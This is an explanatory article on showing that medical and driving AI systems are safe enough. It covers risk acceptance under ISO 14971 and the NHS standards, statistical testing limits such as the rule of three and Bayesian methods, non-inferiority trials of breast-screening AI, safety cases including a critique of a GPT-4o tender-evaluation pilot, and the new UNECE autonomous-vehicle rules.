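A risk that scores 1 is acceptable. A score of 2 is acceptable if further reduction is impractical or would cost more than it is worth. A score of 3 is undesirable, and the organisation may accept it only when further reduction is impractical. At a score of 4, the organisation must remove or control the hazard. A score of 5 is unacceptable.

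The death of one patient counts as "major". "Low" likelihood means something could happen but usually won't, which fits both the AI's rate of 2 critical misses per 1,000 films and the radiologists' rate of 1. Both score 3, so the matrix can't distinguish between them, which is a general weakness of wide bands. It handles correlated failures better because several deaths count as "catastrophic". A fault that could affect hundreds of films scores 4 at the same likelihood, and the hospital has to control it before going ahead.

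The current versions of DCB0129 and DCB0160 date from 2018, before hospitals had generative AI. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* reports that all 11 focus groups held in 2025 wanted to keep the standards mandatory. The groups also found important gaps, including in the governance of AI, and thought the arrangements for checking compliance were insufficient. NHS England consulted on revisions from 29 June to 11 September 2026, according to its *Review of digital clinical safety standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*.

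The legal force of the standards is also changing. Health and care bodies must currently "have regard to" them, which means they can depart from them for good reasons. Laws that took effect in July 2025 and February 2026 allow future versions to require compliance and to bind IT suppliers too. NHS England expects the revised standards to do both.

### When a hospital removes the radiologist

Most AI tools for X-rays are assistive: they mark or describe findings for a radiologist to check. In June 2026 the FDA gave "breakthrough" status, which speeds up its review, to two generative tools that draft chest X-ray reports for a radiologist to check (Palmer, 2026, *FDA gives generative AI in radiology two breakthrough designation nods*). A hospital short of staff might be tempted to let such a tool issue its "normal" reports without a radiologist checking them.

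In the risk file for an assistive AI tool, the manufacturer counts the radiologist's check as a protective measure, so a hospital that drops the check undoes part of the manufacturer's safety work. Suppose the AI makes 2 critical misses per 1,000 films and a radiologist who checks its reports catches half of them. The manufacturer will record a residual rate of 1 per 1,000. Without the check, the rate doubles to 2 per 1,000, even though the software hasn't changed. On 20,000 films a year, that means 40 critical misses instead of 20.

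The benefits change too. An assistive tool draws a radiologist's attention to things they might have overlooked, whereas an autonomous one saves them time. The manufacturer's finding that benefits outweigh risks in assistive use is therefore no evidence that they do in autonomous use.

The hospital would also take on more responsibility. Under the EU Medical Device Regulation, anyone who changes the intended purpose of a device already on the market can acquire the manufacturer's obligations, including the duty to show that it is safe. Lawyers might dispute whether one hospital's internal practice counts as such a change. In England, DCB0160 would require the hospital to assess the change as a new clinical risk, and the radiation rules mentioned earlier would forbid unsigned reports anyway. The safer course is to ask the manufacturer to extend the intended use and repeat the analysis for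 films that no radiologist reads.

An assistive tool can also become autonomous without anybody deciding that it should. If it is right 99 times out of 100, a tired radiologist may start approving its drafts after a glance. *Risk Frameworks Beyond ISO 14971*, an article by the British consultancy Hardian Health, warns that manufacturers sometimes assume a human in the loop removes the risk, when people may rely on the machine instead. ISO 14971 requires manufacturers to check whether a control introduces new risks. For an assistive tool, they should measure how many of the AI's mistakes radiologists catch, both in the first week and after months of use.

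### Weighing the manufacturer's judgement

The device standards account for benefits better than most of the rules used in other industries. Under them, an AI that misses some disease can be acceptable in a clinic where patients would otherwise have no examination, but unacceptable where specialists already do better. Under minimum endogenous mortality, it would be unacceptable in both places.

ISO 14971 requires a file that links each hazard to its estimated risk, the controls and the judgment on whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If an X-ray AI turns out to make 3 critical misses per 1,000 films instead of the estimated 2, a reviewer can find the old figure, see which decisions depended on it and make them again with the new one. A reviewer couldn't do this if a board had approved the AI because it "seemed safe enough", without recording an estimate.

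The main objection is that the manufacturer sets the criteria and profits if its device meets them. Regulators and notified bodies provide some protection, but they examine whether the manufacturer's reasoning is adequate, and a manufacturer can argue carefully for a lenient criterion. Hospitals are in an even weaker position because they usually don't see the whole file, though they are entitled to information about significant residual risks. They can at least ask the manufacturer what its criteria were, when it set them and which risks passed only because of a benefit-risk analysis.

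The probability of software failure is harder to estimate. A metal part wears out at a rate that engineers can measure, but a software fault is present from the start and causes a failure whenever an input triggers it. IEC 62304, the international standard for medical device software, therefore requires manufacturers to assume that the software will fail when they classify how dangerous it is. ISO's draft guide for machine learning advises them to judge a risk by its severity alone if they can't estimate the probability of harm.

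Judging risk by severity alone is cautious but crude. A missed tumour is equally severe whether the AI misses one per 100 films or one per million, so an improved version would appear no safer. Applied strictly, the method would probably rule out any autonomous reading of X-rays, since the worst outcome is always a death, and it would rule out human reading for the same reason.

The provider of the X-ray AI can separate two kinds of failure. Ordinary misses, such as a faint nodule behind a rib, happen often enough that the provider can estimate their probability by counting them in a test. Other faults have not happened yet, such as a new scanner setting that makes the AI call hundreds of diseased films normal, so there is nothing to count. The provider should assume that such a fault will occur and limit the damage, for example by stopping the AI automatically when the share of films it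 calls normal suddenly rises.

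## Showing that the system stays under the limit

Suppose the hypothetical hospital group adopts the cap suggested earlier, no more than one critical miss per 1,000 films that the AI reports as normal. It checks 500 such films and finds no critical miss. The measured rate is zero, but an AI that makes two critical misses per 1,000 would also show none in 500 films about 37% of the time. The group therefore has to compare its cap with the upper confidence bound, the highest failure rate compatible with the test results at a stated confidence level.

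### The rule of three

If a system fails on a share p of cases and the cases are independent, it gets through one case without failing with probability 1 − p, and through n cases with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper confidence bound after a test with no failures is the rate at which such a result would have had only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

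p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, if a system reads n films without a critical miss, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate is about 3/n. After 500 such films, the bound is 6 per 1,000, six times the cap of 1 per 1,000. To meet the cap, the group needs about 3,000 films without a critical miss. If there is one miss, the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7, and the group needs about 4,700 films. With two misses, it needs about 6,300.

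The 3,000 films are ones that the AI has reported as normal. In the British silent trial described earlier, the AI called about a fifth of all films normal, so the group might have to run its AI on 15,000 films to get 3,000. If reviewers overlook half of the AI's misses, finding none in 3,000 films only supports an upper bound of 2 misses per 1,000.

As Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, the 95% means that an AI whose true failure rate is above the cap would have at most a 5% chance of completing the test without a failure. If twenty AIs with rates just above the cap took the test, about one would pass. The 95% is easy to misread as the probability that the AI is safe.

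The group must also decide before the test how many misses it will allow. Otherwise it could start with 3,000 films, extend the test to 4,700 if there is a miss, and extend it to 6,300 if there is another. An AI with a miss rate exactly at the cap would then have three chances to pass, and would pass about 9% of the time instead of 5%.

### Good systems that fail the test

A test that rarely passes a bad system may also rarely pass a good one. In the earlier ALARP example, the group sent the films about which the AI was least certain to radiologists, and the AI's rate of critical misses on the rest fell to 0.8 per 1,000. That is under the cap. But the AI would get through 3,000 films without a critical miss only 9% of the time, because 0.9992³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.09. Allowing one or two misses in a longer test hardly helps:

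| Test | Passes at a true rate of 0.8 per 1,000 | At 0.5 | At 0.2 | At 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 films, no critical miss | 9% | 22% | 55% | 74% |
| 4,700 films, at most one | 11% | 31% | 75% | 92% |
| 6,300 films, at most two | 12% | 39% | 87% | 97% |

The chance that a test passes a system that really is under the limit is its power. Researchers often plan for 80%. For a limit p₀ and a true rate p₁, the number of cases needed is about

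n = [(1.645 × √p₀ + 0.842 × √p₁) / (p₀ − p₁)]²

where 1.645 comes from the 95% confidence and 0.842 from the 80% power. With p₀ = 0.001 and p₁ = 0.0008, n is about 144,000 films. The AI would make about 115 critical misses on them, and would pass if it made no more than about 124.

The group's AI would take more than seven years to clear that many films. At five minutes each, checking them would take a radiologist 12,000 hours, or nine times the hours the plan saves in a year. The group would do better to improve the AI or send more films to radiologists. If that brought the rate down to 0.2 critical misses per 1,000, the AI would have an 87% chance of passing the test with 6,300 films. The gap between the system's true rate and the limit affects how much testing is needed more than almost anything else, and a provider that aims for a rate just below the limit may never be able to prove that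 its system meets it.

### Limits too low to test

By the same arithmetic, aviation's limit for catastrophic failures, one per billion hours, is too low to test directly. Under the rule of three, showing that a system stays below it takes three billion hours without a failure. That would take one computer about 340,000 years, or a thousand computers running at once about 340 years.

Two papers from 1993 explain why this problem is hard to avoid. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system that is allowed to fail once in a billion ten-hour missions. On average, a single copy would run for more than a million years before its first failure, and 10,000 copies running at once would take 114 years to produce one.

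Fixing faults as they appear doesn't shorten the test enough. The common faults show up early, and the rare ones that remain take longer to find and improve the system less when fixed. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives figures for a military-style command and control program. At the 40th failure, the total testing time was 22 times the average time between failures that the program had reached by then, and at the 130th it was 70 times. Each repair can also introduce a new fault.

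Letting several programs vote would help if they failed independently. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who had 27 versions of one program written separately and ran them on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than independence would predict, partly because some inputs are hard for everyone. Two X-ray AIs from different companies could likewise both miss a nodule behind the heart. To show that they rarely do, the hospital would have to test the pair together, so it would face the original testing problem again.

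Testing faster than real time is more promising for the X-ray AI than for a flight computer. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system with one input an hour needs about 32 years of testing if each test takes a tenth of a second, compared with over a million years for one with ten inputs a second. An AI could probably read a year's stored films in a day or two. But testers also have to establish the right answer for every film, and that work doesn't get faster.

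Road deaths lie between the two cases. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for RAND, started from the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. With a fleet of 100 self-driving cars running day and night at 25 miles an hour, they found:

| What the test has to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, if no failure occurs | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 3.9 million miles (2 months) |
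| Rate lower than the human one, if it is truly 20% lower (80% power) | 11 billion miles (500 years) | 161 million miles (7.3 years) |

Derek Jones, a software engineer, objected on a mailing list in December 2025 that 100 cars was an arbitrary choice. A fleet of 100,000, each driving an hour a day, could cover billions of miles in a few years. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that Kalra and Paddock were asking how to justify mass use before it begins, and a company with 100,000 cars on the road has already begun it. Waymo's experience supports this point. Its 271 million driverless miles are close to the 275 million in the table, but its taxis drove them among the public and with software that changed during that time.

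### What prior evidence can add

By the time engineers release a car or an X-ray AI, they have reviewed its design, tested its parts and perhaps built similar systems, so they have more evidence than a test without failures. Bayesian inference combines this evidence with the test results. It starts with a prior, a set of probabilities assigned to the possible failure rates before the test, and then shifts probability toward the rates that make the observed result more likely.

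When failures are rare, the choice of prior can determine whether a system appears to meet the limit. Littlewood and Strigini show that an observer who starts with no opinion and sees a system run for t hours without failing should give it an even chance of running for another t hours without failing. Such an observer would need to see a billion hours without failure before giving the system an even chance of lasting another billion. Anyone who reaches that conclusion after a thousand hours of testing must be relying almost entirely on what they believed beforehand.

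Conservative Bayesian inference does not require a full prior. In Zhao and colleagues' version, an assessor states how confident they are that the system meets an engineering goal stricter than the limit, and gives the lowest failure rate any real system could have. Many priors fit these statements. The method uses the one that gives the least favourable conclusion, so that the assessor doesn't unknowingly add optimistic assumptions.

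After n cases with no failures, the least favourable prior divides all the probability between two rates. With probability θ the system is exactly at its goal g, and otherwise it is just above the limit L. The assessor's confidence that the system is within the limit is then at least

θ(1 − g)ⁿ / [θ(1 − g)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − L)ⁿ]

Zhao and colleagues set L at the human rate of road deaths and g at a hundredth of it. An assessor who was 90% confident beforehand that the car met the goal would need 69 million miles without a death to be 95% confident that it was within the limit. One who was only 10% confident would need 476 million. (The 275 million miles of Kalra and Paddock give a different kind of confidence, but regulators use both kinds to make the same decision.)

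For the X-ray AI, suppose the goal is 0.1 critical misses per 1,000 films, a tenth of the cap:

| Confidence before the test that the AI meets the goal | Films without a critical miss needed for 95% confidence in the cap |
|---|---|
| 90% | 830 |
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 10% | 5,710 |

Strong prior evidence would let the group test 830 films instead of 3,000. But if the 90% figure was too optimistic, the shorter test gives much less protection. The group's original AI, which makes two critical misses per 1,000 films, would get through 830 films without a critical miss 19% of the time, but through 3,000 only about once in 400 attempts.

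So the method depends on where the 90% comes from. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on the fraction of similar systems, checked in similar ways, that turned out to be safe after long use. They also hope that a simple safety system, such as one that brings a car to a stop, can be verified by conventional means even if the main AI can't. X-ray reading has no obvious equivalent. Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for track records. If n earlier products all succeeded and nothing else is known, the chance that the next will succeed is (n + 1)/(n + 2), so reaching 90% takes eight earlier successes. A provider would need eight comparable X-ray AIs, each already shown to make no more than one critical miss per 10,000 films, and it is doubtful that any provider has even one such AI.

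Under this method, a failure during the test can greatly increase the amount of testing required. In an example by Zhao and colleagues, with 90% prior confidence and a limit somewhat stricter than the human rate, one death raises the requirement to 3.9 billion miles. A standard Bayesian calculation that treats all rates as equally likely beforehand gives 1.15 billion. The least favourable prior allows for the possibility that a good system would almost never fail, in which case even one failure suggests that the system is bad.

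Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, extend the method to systems that can fail in two ways, by missing a danger or by raising a false alarm. If the prior evidence allows that a good system might never make one of these errors, one such error reduces the guaranteed confidence to zero, and later successes cannot restore it. If experience with similar systems supports a minimum rate above zero for each type of error, confidence can recover, but in one example this takes about a thousand times as many further successes as predicted by a calculation that ignores error type. An assessor whose log records only "failure" can therefore reach an optimistic conclusion even with a method designed to be cautious. The hospital should record each error's type during the test, because it may be impossible to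 reconstruct afterwards.

### Non-inferiority trials

The calculations so far treat the limit as a known number. When the limit is human performance, it is also an estimate and can change over time. Kalra and Paddock note that the American road death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. A randomised trial deals with this by measuring the human and AI services at the same time on similar people.

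A non-inferiority trial requires evidence that the new service is not worse than the comparator by more than a set amount, called the non-inferiority margin. The researchers choose the margin before the trial starts, then use the results to calculate a confidence interval for the difference or ratio between the two. The new service passes only if the whole interval lies on the acceptable side of the margin. Finding no statistically significant difference isn't enough to show that the two are equal, because a small trial can miss a real difference.

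The largest such trial of AI in breast screening took place in Sweden. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on 105,934 women randomly assigned to two groups between April 2021 and December 2022. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, an AI sent each mammogram to one radiologist or two and marked suspicious areas for them.

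The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed between two screening rounds, or within two years of a woman's last round. The margin was 20%, so the whole confidence interval for the ratio of the AI group's rate to the control group's had to be below 1.20.

| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
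| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The ratio was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so AI-supported screening narrowly passed. With a margin of 15%, it would have failed on the same data. The result also depended on the AI group doing better than the control group. If the two services had been truly equal, a trial of this size would have had roughly a one in four chance of passing.

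"No worse" means that an increase of 20% or more in interval cancers is unlikely. The trial did not show that AI reduces them. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the absolute difference as 0.21 fewer per 1,000 women, with a confidence interval from 0.70 fewer to 0.28 more. For 100,000 women, the data are compatible with anything from 70 fewer interval cancers to 28 more.

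The ratio can also understate the difference between the groups, because some interval cancers were too small to see at screening, or not there at all, so no reader could have found them. These cancers occur equally in both groups and pull the ratio towards 1. If they made up half of the control group's interval cancers, an overall rise of 20% would mean a 40% rise in those that a reader could have prevented.

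The improvement in sensitivity is stronger evidence in the AI's favour, since it was statistically significant. In this trial, sensitivity rose for invasive cancers but not for in-situ cancers, which haven't spread into surrounding tissue. This suggests that the improvement didn't come merely from finding more harmless cancers. The AI group also had fewer large interval cancers (38 against 48), although the researchers didn't formally test that difference.

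None of this supports removing the radiologist, because at least one radiologist read every mammogram in the trial's AI group. The hospital group would need its own very large trial to justify that. If the AI and the radiologists each made one critical miss per 1,000 films, a trial with a 20% margin would need about 470,000 films in each group to have an 80% chance of passing. Having both read the same films would reduce the number, but the hospital group would then lose the AI's savings during the trial.

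Choosing a margin is a value judgement, like choosing a limit. In the Swedish trial, a 20% margin meant accepting up to 35 possible extra interval cancers per 100,000 women in return for less reading. Margins can also accumulate, as small increases in marginal risk do. If four successive systems were each 20% worse than the last, the service would end up about twice as bad as the original.

### Levy and Perl's proposal

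Levy and Perl, whose proposal leaves the limit to an authority, offer a quicker way to test whether a system meets it. Their test needs no access to the inside of the model:

1. Choose images at random from a category, such as "pedestrian", and keep those that the model classifies correctly.
2. Make many slightly altered copies of each image, for example with added glare or noise.
3. Record the model's highest confidence in any wrong answer for each copy.
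4. Check that these scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), if necessary after a mathematical transformation.
5. Use the curve to estimate how often an altered copy would fool the model.
6. Average the estimates over all the images and add a margin for sampling error.

The margin comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of a random sample is likely to be from the true average. For values between 0 and 1, the chance that the true average exceeds the sample's by t or more is at most e^(−2nt²). Setting this chance to α gives

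n = ln(1/α) / (2t²)

Levy and Perl write that a developer can use the inequality to calculate in advance how many samples are needed to certify a failure probability of one in a billion with 99% confidence. They don't give the number, but with t = 10⁻⁹ and α = 0.01, it is ln(100)/(2 × 10⁻¹⁸), or about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ samples. A computer processing a million images a second would need about 73,000 years to process them all.

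Hoeffding's inequality requires far more samples than the rule of three because it doesn't account for how little rare failures vary from sample to sample. If failures are counted directly, 4.6 billion samples without a failure would support the same claim at 99% confidence. Even at the X-ray AI's cap of 1 per 1,000, the inequality requires 2.3 million samples, while a direct count requires 4,600 without a failure. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the inequality is conservative and that safe models might fail to get a certificate.

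The larger problem, which a better inequality would not solve, is that the test measures only robustness, or how often small changes to an image alter a correct answer. The field error rate also includes images the model gets wrong from the start, which step 1 discards. An X-ray AI that always missed tumours behind the heart could get a perfect score if noise never changed its answers on other films. The units also differ, since the authority's limit in the proposal is per hour while the test gives a probability per altered image.

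The bell curve in steps 4 and 5 lets the method estimate the probability of very rare failures without seeing any. But a failure with a probability of one in a billion lies about six standard deviations from the middle of the curve, where a sample of ordinary size has no data. The estimates were within 1% of exact calculations on small neural networks. In another comparison, on text with typing errors, they were off by about 0.17 percentage points. That error is small enough for many purposes, but it is more than a million times larger than a failure probability of one in a billion.

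Levy and Perl illustrate the procedure with an automatic braking system, but they report no test data for it and list certifying a real system as future work. The hospital could still use a robustness test to check whether a slightly noisier scanner would change the AI's reports, though it would also need to count the AI's misses on real films.

### When the test doesn't match the use

A confidence bound accounts for chance variation in the sample, but not for differences between the sampled cases and those the system will see in use. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a Google system that was first tested on 115,973 stored mammograms from five British screening services. It was more sensitive than the first human reader, and its specificity was no worse within a margin of 5%. When the researchers then ran it silently at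 12 sites, the incoming images differed enough from the stored ones that they had to recalibrate its cut-off. Testing it on more of the stored mammograms would not have revealed this difference.

The rule of three also assumes independent cases. Suppose the hospital's 3,000 test films come from 1,000 patients with three films each, and the AI's failures on the same patient's films have a correlation of 0.5. A standard correction divides the sample size by 1 + (3 − 1) × 0.5 = 2. The films then count as only 1,500, and the bound after a test with no failures is 2 per 1,000. Equipment problems can be worse. If one hospital in 50 uses a scanner setting that causes AI errors, a test at ten randomly chosen hospitals has an 82% chance of missing that setting, however many films each hospital supplies.

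Salako and Muhammad calculated how confidence in a system changes when an assessor isn't sure that cases are independent. Confidence rises with each success at first, but after a long enough run it begins to fall and eventually approaches zero. This happens because a system that fails often in some conditions can still have a very long run of successes while conditions stay favourable, so the run becomes less and less informative about the next change. Spreading a test over many sites, scanners and seasons is therefore better than lengthening it at one site.

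Even a large test can include too few films from a small group of patients to show that the system stays under the cap for them. Suppose a tenth of the 3,000 films come from people who have had lung surgery. If the system has no failures on those 300 films, the upper bound on its failure rate for that group is 3/300, or 10 per 1,000, which is ten times the cap. Testing the group to the same standard takes 3,000 films from that group. The hospital would have to collect them deliberately or wait for them to accumulate while testing about 30,000 films in all.

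The Swedish trial had the same difficulty despite its size. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports that sensitivity among women with extremely dense breasts was 71.1% with AI and 60% without. The trial's overall figures imply about 420 cancers in the AI group and 355 in the control group. If a tenth of those cancers were among these women, the 11-percentage-point difference would have a margin of error of about 21 points either way. The result would be encouraging but would not rule out that the AI did worse for these women.

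Where a group is too small to test, the hospital can keep sending its films to radiologists until enough evidence accumulates.

Strictly, updating the software creates a new system, whose count of clean cases starts again from zero. Levy and Perl require a new certificate after every material update. The calculation also assumes that neither the system nor its use changes. Strigini concedes that this assumption is normally wrong, but argues that the calculation is still useful because it shows how little a test could prove even under ideal conditions.

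Zhao and colleagues calculated how much of the old evidence an assessor could keep after a system or its surroundings change. Suppose a car has driven the 69 million miles needed to show that it is no deadlier than human drivers, and its maker then updates the software. The new version needs no further testing if the assessor is certain that it is no worse than the old one. If the assessor is 99% confident, the car needs another 19 million miles without a death, and at 80% it needs 170 million. That is more than the original version needed, because the assessor started with 90% confidence that the original met its engineering goal and has not claimed the same for the new version. The same figures apply when a company moves an unchanged car to a new city and is 99% or 80% confident that the roads there are no more dangerous.

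The provider of the X-ray AI can rerun each new version on the stored test films overnight. This works well for detecting new faults, but with each rerun, a pass becomes less reliable as proof that the system is under the cap. A provider that sees which films the AI misread will tend to fix those errors, and the next result will look better than the AI's performance on other films. Even without this tuning, a system exactly at the cap has a 5% chance of passing each test on fresh films, and a better than even chance of passing at least once in 14 attempts. The hospital should ask how many versions the provider tested before one passed, and keep some films that the provider has never seen.

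## Making the safety case

Suppose the hypothetical hospital group improves its AI and the new version makes two critical misses in 6,300 films, just few enough to pass the test for the cap of one per 1,000. The director who has to approve it still doesn't know why the cap is one per 1,000, whether next year's films will resemble the test films, or what would make the group switch the AI off.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The group making the case states what it will use the AI for, which limit the AI must meet, why that limit is right, and why the test results show that the AI meets it. The group also lists what would invalidate the claim, such as a new make of scanner or an unannounced software update, so that everybody knows in advance when the approval lapses.

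### Claims, arguments and evidence

Many safety cases consist of claims, evidence and arguments. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a claim as a statement that is either true or false, evidence as something that establishes facts, such as test results, and an argument as the rule that connects the two. The argument is easy to leave out because it seems obvious. For example, the evidence "two critical misses in 6,300 films" supports the claim "the AI is safe enough" only if the films resemble those the AI will read, the reviewers would have noticed any other misses, and two misses are few enough.

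In outline, the hospital group's case might look like this:

- Main claim: the AI is acceptably safe to issue final "normal" reports on adult chest X-rays at the group's six hospitals, if the films it is least certain about go to a radiologist.
  1. Claim: one critical miss per 1,000 "normal" reports is the right limit.
     - Argument: the group's radiologists do no better, and a lower limit would take more of their time than it is worth.
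     - Evidence: an audit of the radiologists' reports, and the cost of each further recheck.
  2. Claim: the AI stays under the limit.
     - Argument: an AI above the limit would have at most a 5% chance of passing the test.
     - Evidence: two critical misses in 6,300 films.
  3. Claim: the test films resemble the films the AI will read.
     - Argument: they come from the same scanners and the same kinds of patient.
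     - Evidence: scanner and patient records from four hospitals. *None from the other two, which use a different make of scanner.*
  4. Claim: one fault can't harm many patients before somebody stops the AI.
     - Argument: the AI stops automatically if the share of films it calls normal suddenly rises.
     - Evidence: a drill in which engineers fed it altered images.

The gap is in the support for the third claim, and the upper confidence bound doesn't reflect it. The group must either collect films from the other two hospitals or limit the main claim to four hospitals and leave radiologists to read the films elsewhere.

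Real safety cases for AI often don't fully support the first claim. Lee and colleagues reviewed 112 studies, collected up to August 2025, and found that many comparative claims relied on a "no worse than" baseline without giving a numerical limit or establishing whether anyone had checked the baseline. Many also didn't state how independent, recent or reproducible their evidence was. At most a tenth of the studies linked their claims to monitoring after release.

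### AI in government tender evaluation

Lee and colleagues, most of whom work at CSIRO, Australia's national research agency, then applied their method to a pilot system for evaluating government tenders. Two people normally score each supplier's bid separately, against criteria such as compliance, value for money and risk. If their scores differ, they discuss the bid or a third person decides. The pilot replaced one of the two people with OpenAI's GPT-4o. The developers did not train it on past evaluations, so that it would not agree with people merely because it had learned from their old decisions. It received only the bid and the scoring criteria.

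A tender has no score that everyone accepts as correct, so Lee and colleagues made the relative claim that the new process, which pairs a person with the AI, is "at least as safe, fair, and reliable" as the old one, which pairs two people. They had both kinds of pair assess 200 synthetic tenders, prepared from historical scoring criteria, under the same protocol. Pairs of people were inconsistent in 3.0% of cases on average, and pairs of a person and the AI in 2.8%. The researchers concluded that the new process was no worse than the old one, that its inconsistency rate was below a "predefined acceptance threshold" of 5% with 95% confidence, and that government could safely adopt it.

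The sample is small for that conclusion. A rate of 2.8% would be 5.6 of the 200 tenders, so the researchers must have averaged over several pairs or counted something smaller than a tender. If each tender counted once, five or six disagreements would give an upper confidence bound of 5.2% to 5.8%, which is above the threshold. Counting several scores per tender would lower the bound, but by less than it would if scores for the same bid were independent.

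The study also uses the 5% threshold in two ways. It first defines the threshold as a limit on the difference between the two processes, which was −0.2 percentage points, and then compares it with the AI process's own inconsistency rate of 2.8%. The first use would let inconsistency rise from 3% to 8% and the second from 3% to 5%, and few people would describe either increase as "no worse".

The study also doesn't explain who chose 5%, or why. Lee and colleagues left out the type of argument that justifies a standard because, they say, procurement policy already accepts review by two people. That is a reason to use human reviewers as the comparator, but it doesn't justify 5% or any other number. The omission is odd because the paper's own template for threshold-based arguments requires the threshold to be justified.

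A larger sample and a better threshold would still leave the main problem, which is that agreement isn't correctness. In the existing process, disagreement is useful, because it sends a doubtful bid to discussion or to a third person. Suppose each reviewer makes a yes-or-no decision on 1,000 bids and gets 20 wrong. Two people err independently, but the AI shares half of its errors with the person it works with:

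| Per 1,000 bids | Two people | One person and the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions by each reviewer | 20 | 20 |
| Reviewers disagree, so somebody looks again | 39 | 20 |
| Both wrong, so nobody notices | 0.4 | 10 |

The pair with the AI looks about twice as consistent but lets 25 times as many errors through. Real pairs of people share some errors too, so the contrast would be smaller in practice. But the inconsistency rate can be low either because the AI is good or because it repeats its colleague's mistakes. If the AI and its colleague both favour well-known suppliers, a small firm can lose a contract unfairly with no disagreement on record.

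The pilot also differs from the test in that the AI is supposed to assist the remaining reviewer with written assessments and justifications, whereas the reviewers in the test worked independently. A reviewer who reads the AI's assessments before scoring will probably agree with them more often.

The study therefore shows that GPT-4o disagreed with people about as often as people disagreed with each other on 200 artificial bids. This is useful to know, since a 20% disagreement rate would have been bad news, but it doesn't establish that the process is fair or safe. Including some bids with known faults, such as a missing compulsory certificate, would have given stronger evidence, because each of those has a right answer.

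### UL 4600 and the UN driving regulations

Self-driving vehicles had a standard for safety cases before most other kinds of AI. According to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023), UL 4600 first appeared in 2020, and its third edition added examples for trucks. The standard calls for claims, arguments and evidence throughout a product's life, with both self-assessment and independent assessment, but doesn't prescribe a technology or a design. Philip Koopman, who led its development, described it to Underwriters Laboratories as a set of requirements and lessons that inform what goes into a safety case. Engineers still use it. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) combines it with a newer international standard.

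Governments have now taken up the same approach. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the United Nations forum for vehicle regulations, WP.29, adopted the first global rules for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026. *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026) explains that the rules come in two versions. UN Regulation No. 185 is for places where an authority must approve a vehicle before sale, such as the European Union and Japan. It binds the countries that apply it, and they recognise each other's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is for countries such as the United States, Canada and China, which decide whether to write it into national law.

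Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. The formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object. The regulation will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object, so the likely date is the end of January 2027. UN News had reported in *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* that it was expected to take effect in about a month.

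Both versions require an automated system to pose no unreasonable risk and to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, a benchmark Britain also chose. The manufacturer demonstrates this in a safety case, supported by simulation, track tests and driving on real roads. Auditors check the manufacturer's safety management system, which is how it organises safety work from design to retirement. After release, the manufacturer must report critical events promptly and submit safety data every year.

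The rules set no single pass mark. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) contrasts the safety case with a "bright-line performance metric". In a session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group explains that the drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests. This makes sense for a task as open-ended as driving. If the rules listed fifty test situations, manufacturers would make sure their cars passed those, but a car could still fail to stop for a school bus. Under a safety case, the manufacturer has to argue that it has covered the situations it could reasonably foresee, and the authority can challenge its list of situations.

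Nobody knows exactly what counts as safe enough under the careful-driver standard. Proposed wording in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes the careful driver as a general concept. Manufacturers would explain how they apply it, and no approach would rank above another. One company could compare its cars with crash data for sober drivers and another with a model of how a good driver brakes, so the same car might pass under one approach and fail under the other. WP.29 had the full guidance document on its list for November 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026).

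Carmakers and consumer advocates both complained about this when the US road safety regulator asked for comments on the draft. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents manufacturers, wrote that the careful-driver benchmark "lacks objective measurement criteria" and that the draft did not specify how many test scenarios are sufficient. Consumer Reports (2026) also wanted objective criteria, so that the regulator could check compliance.

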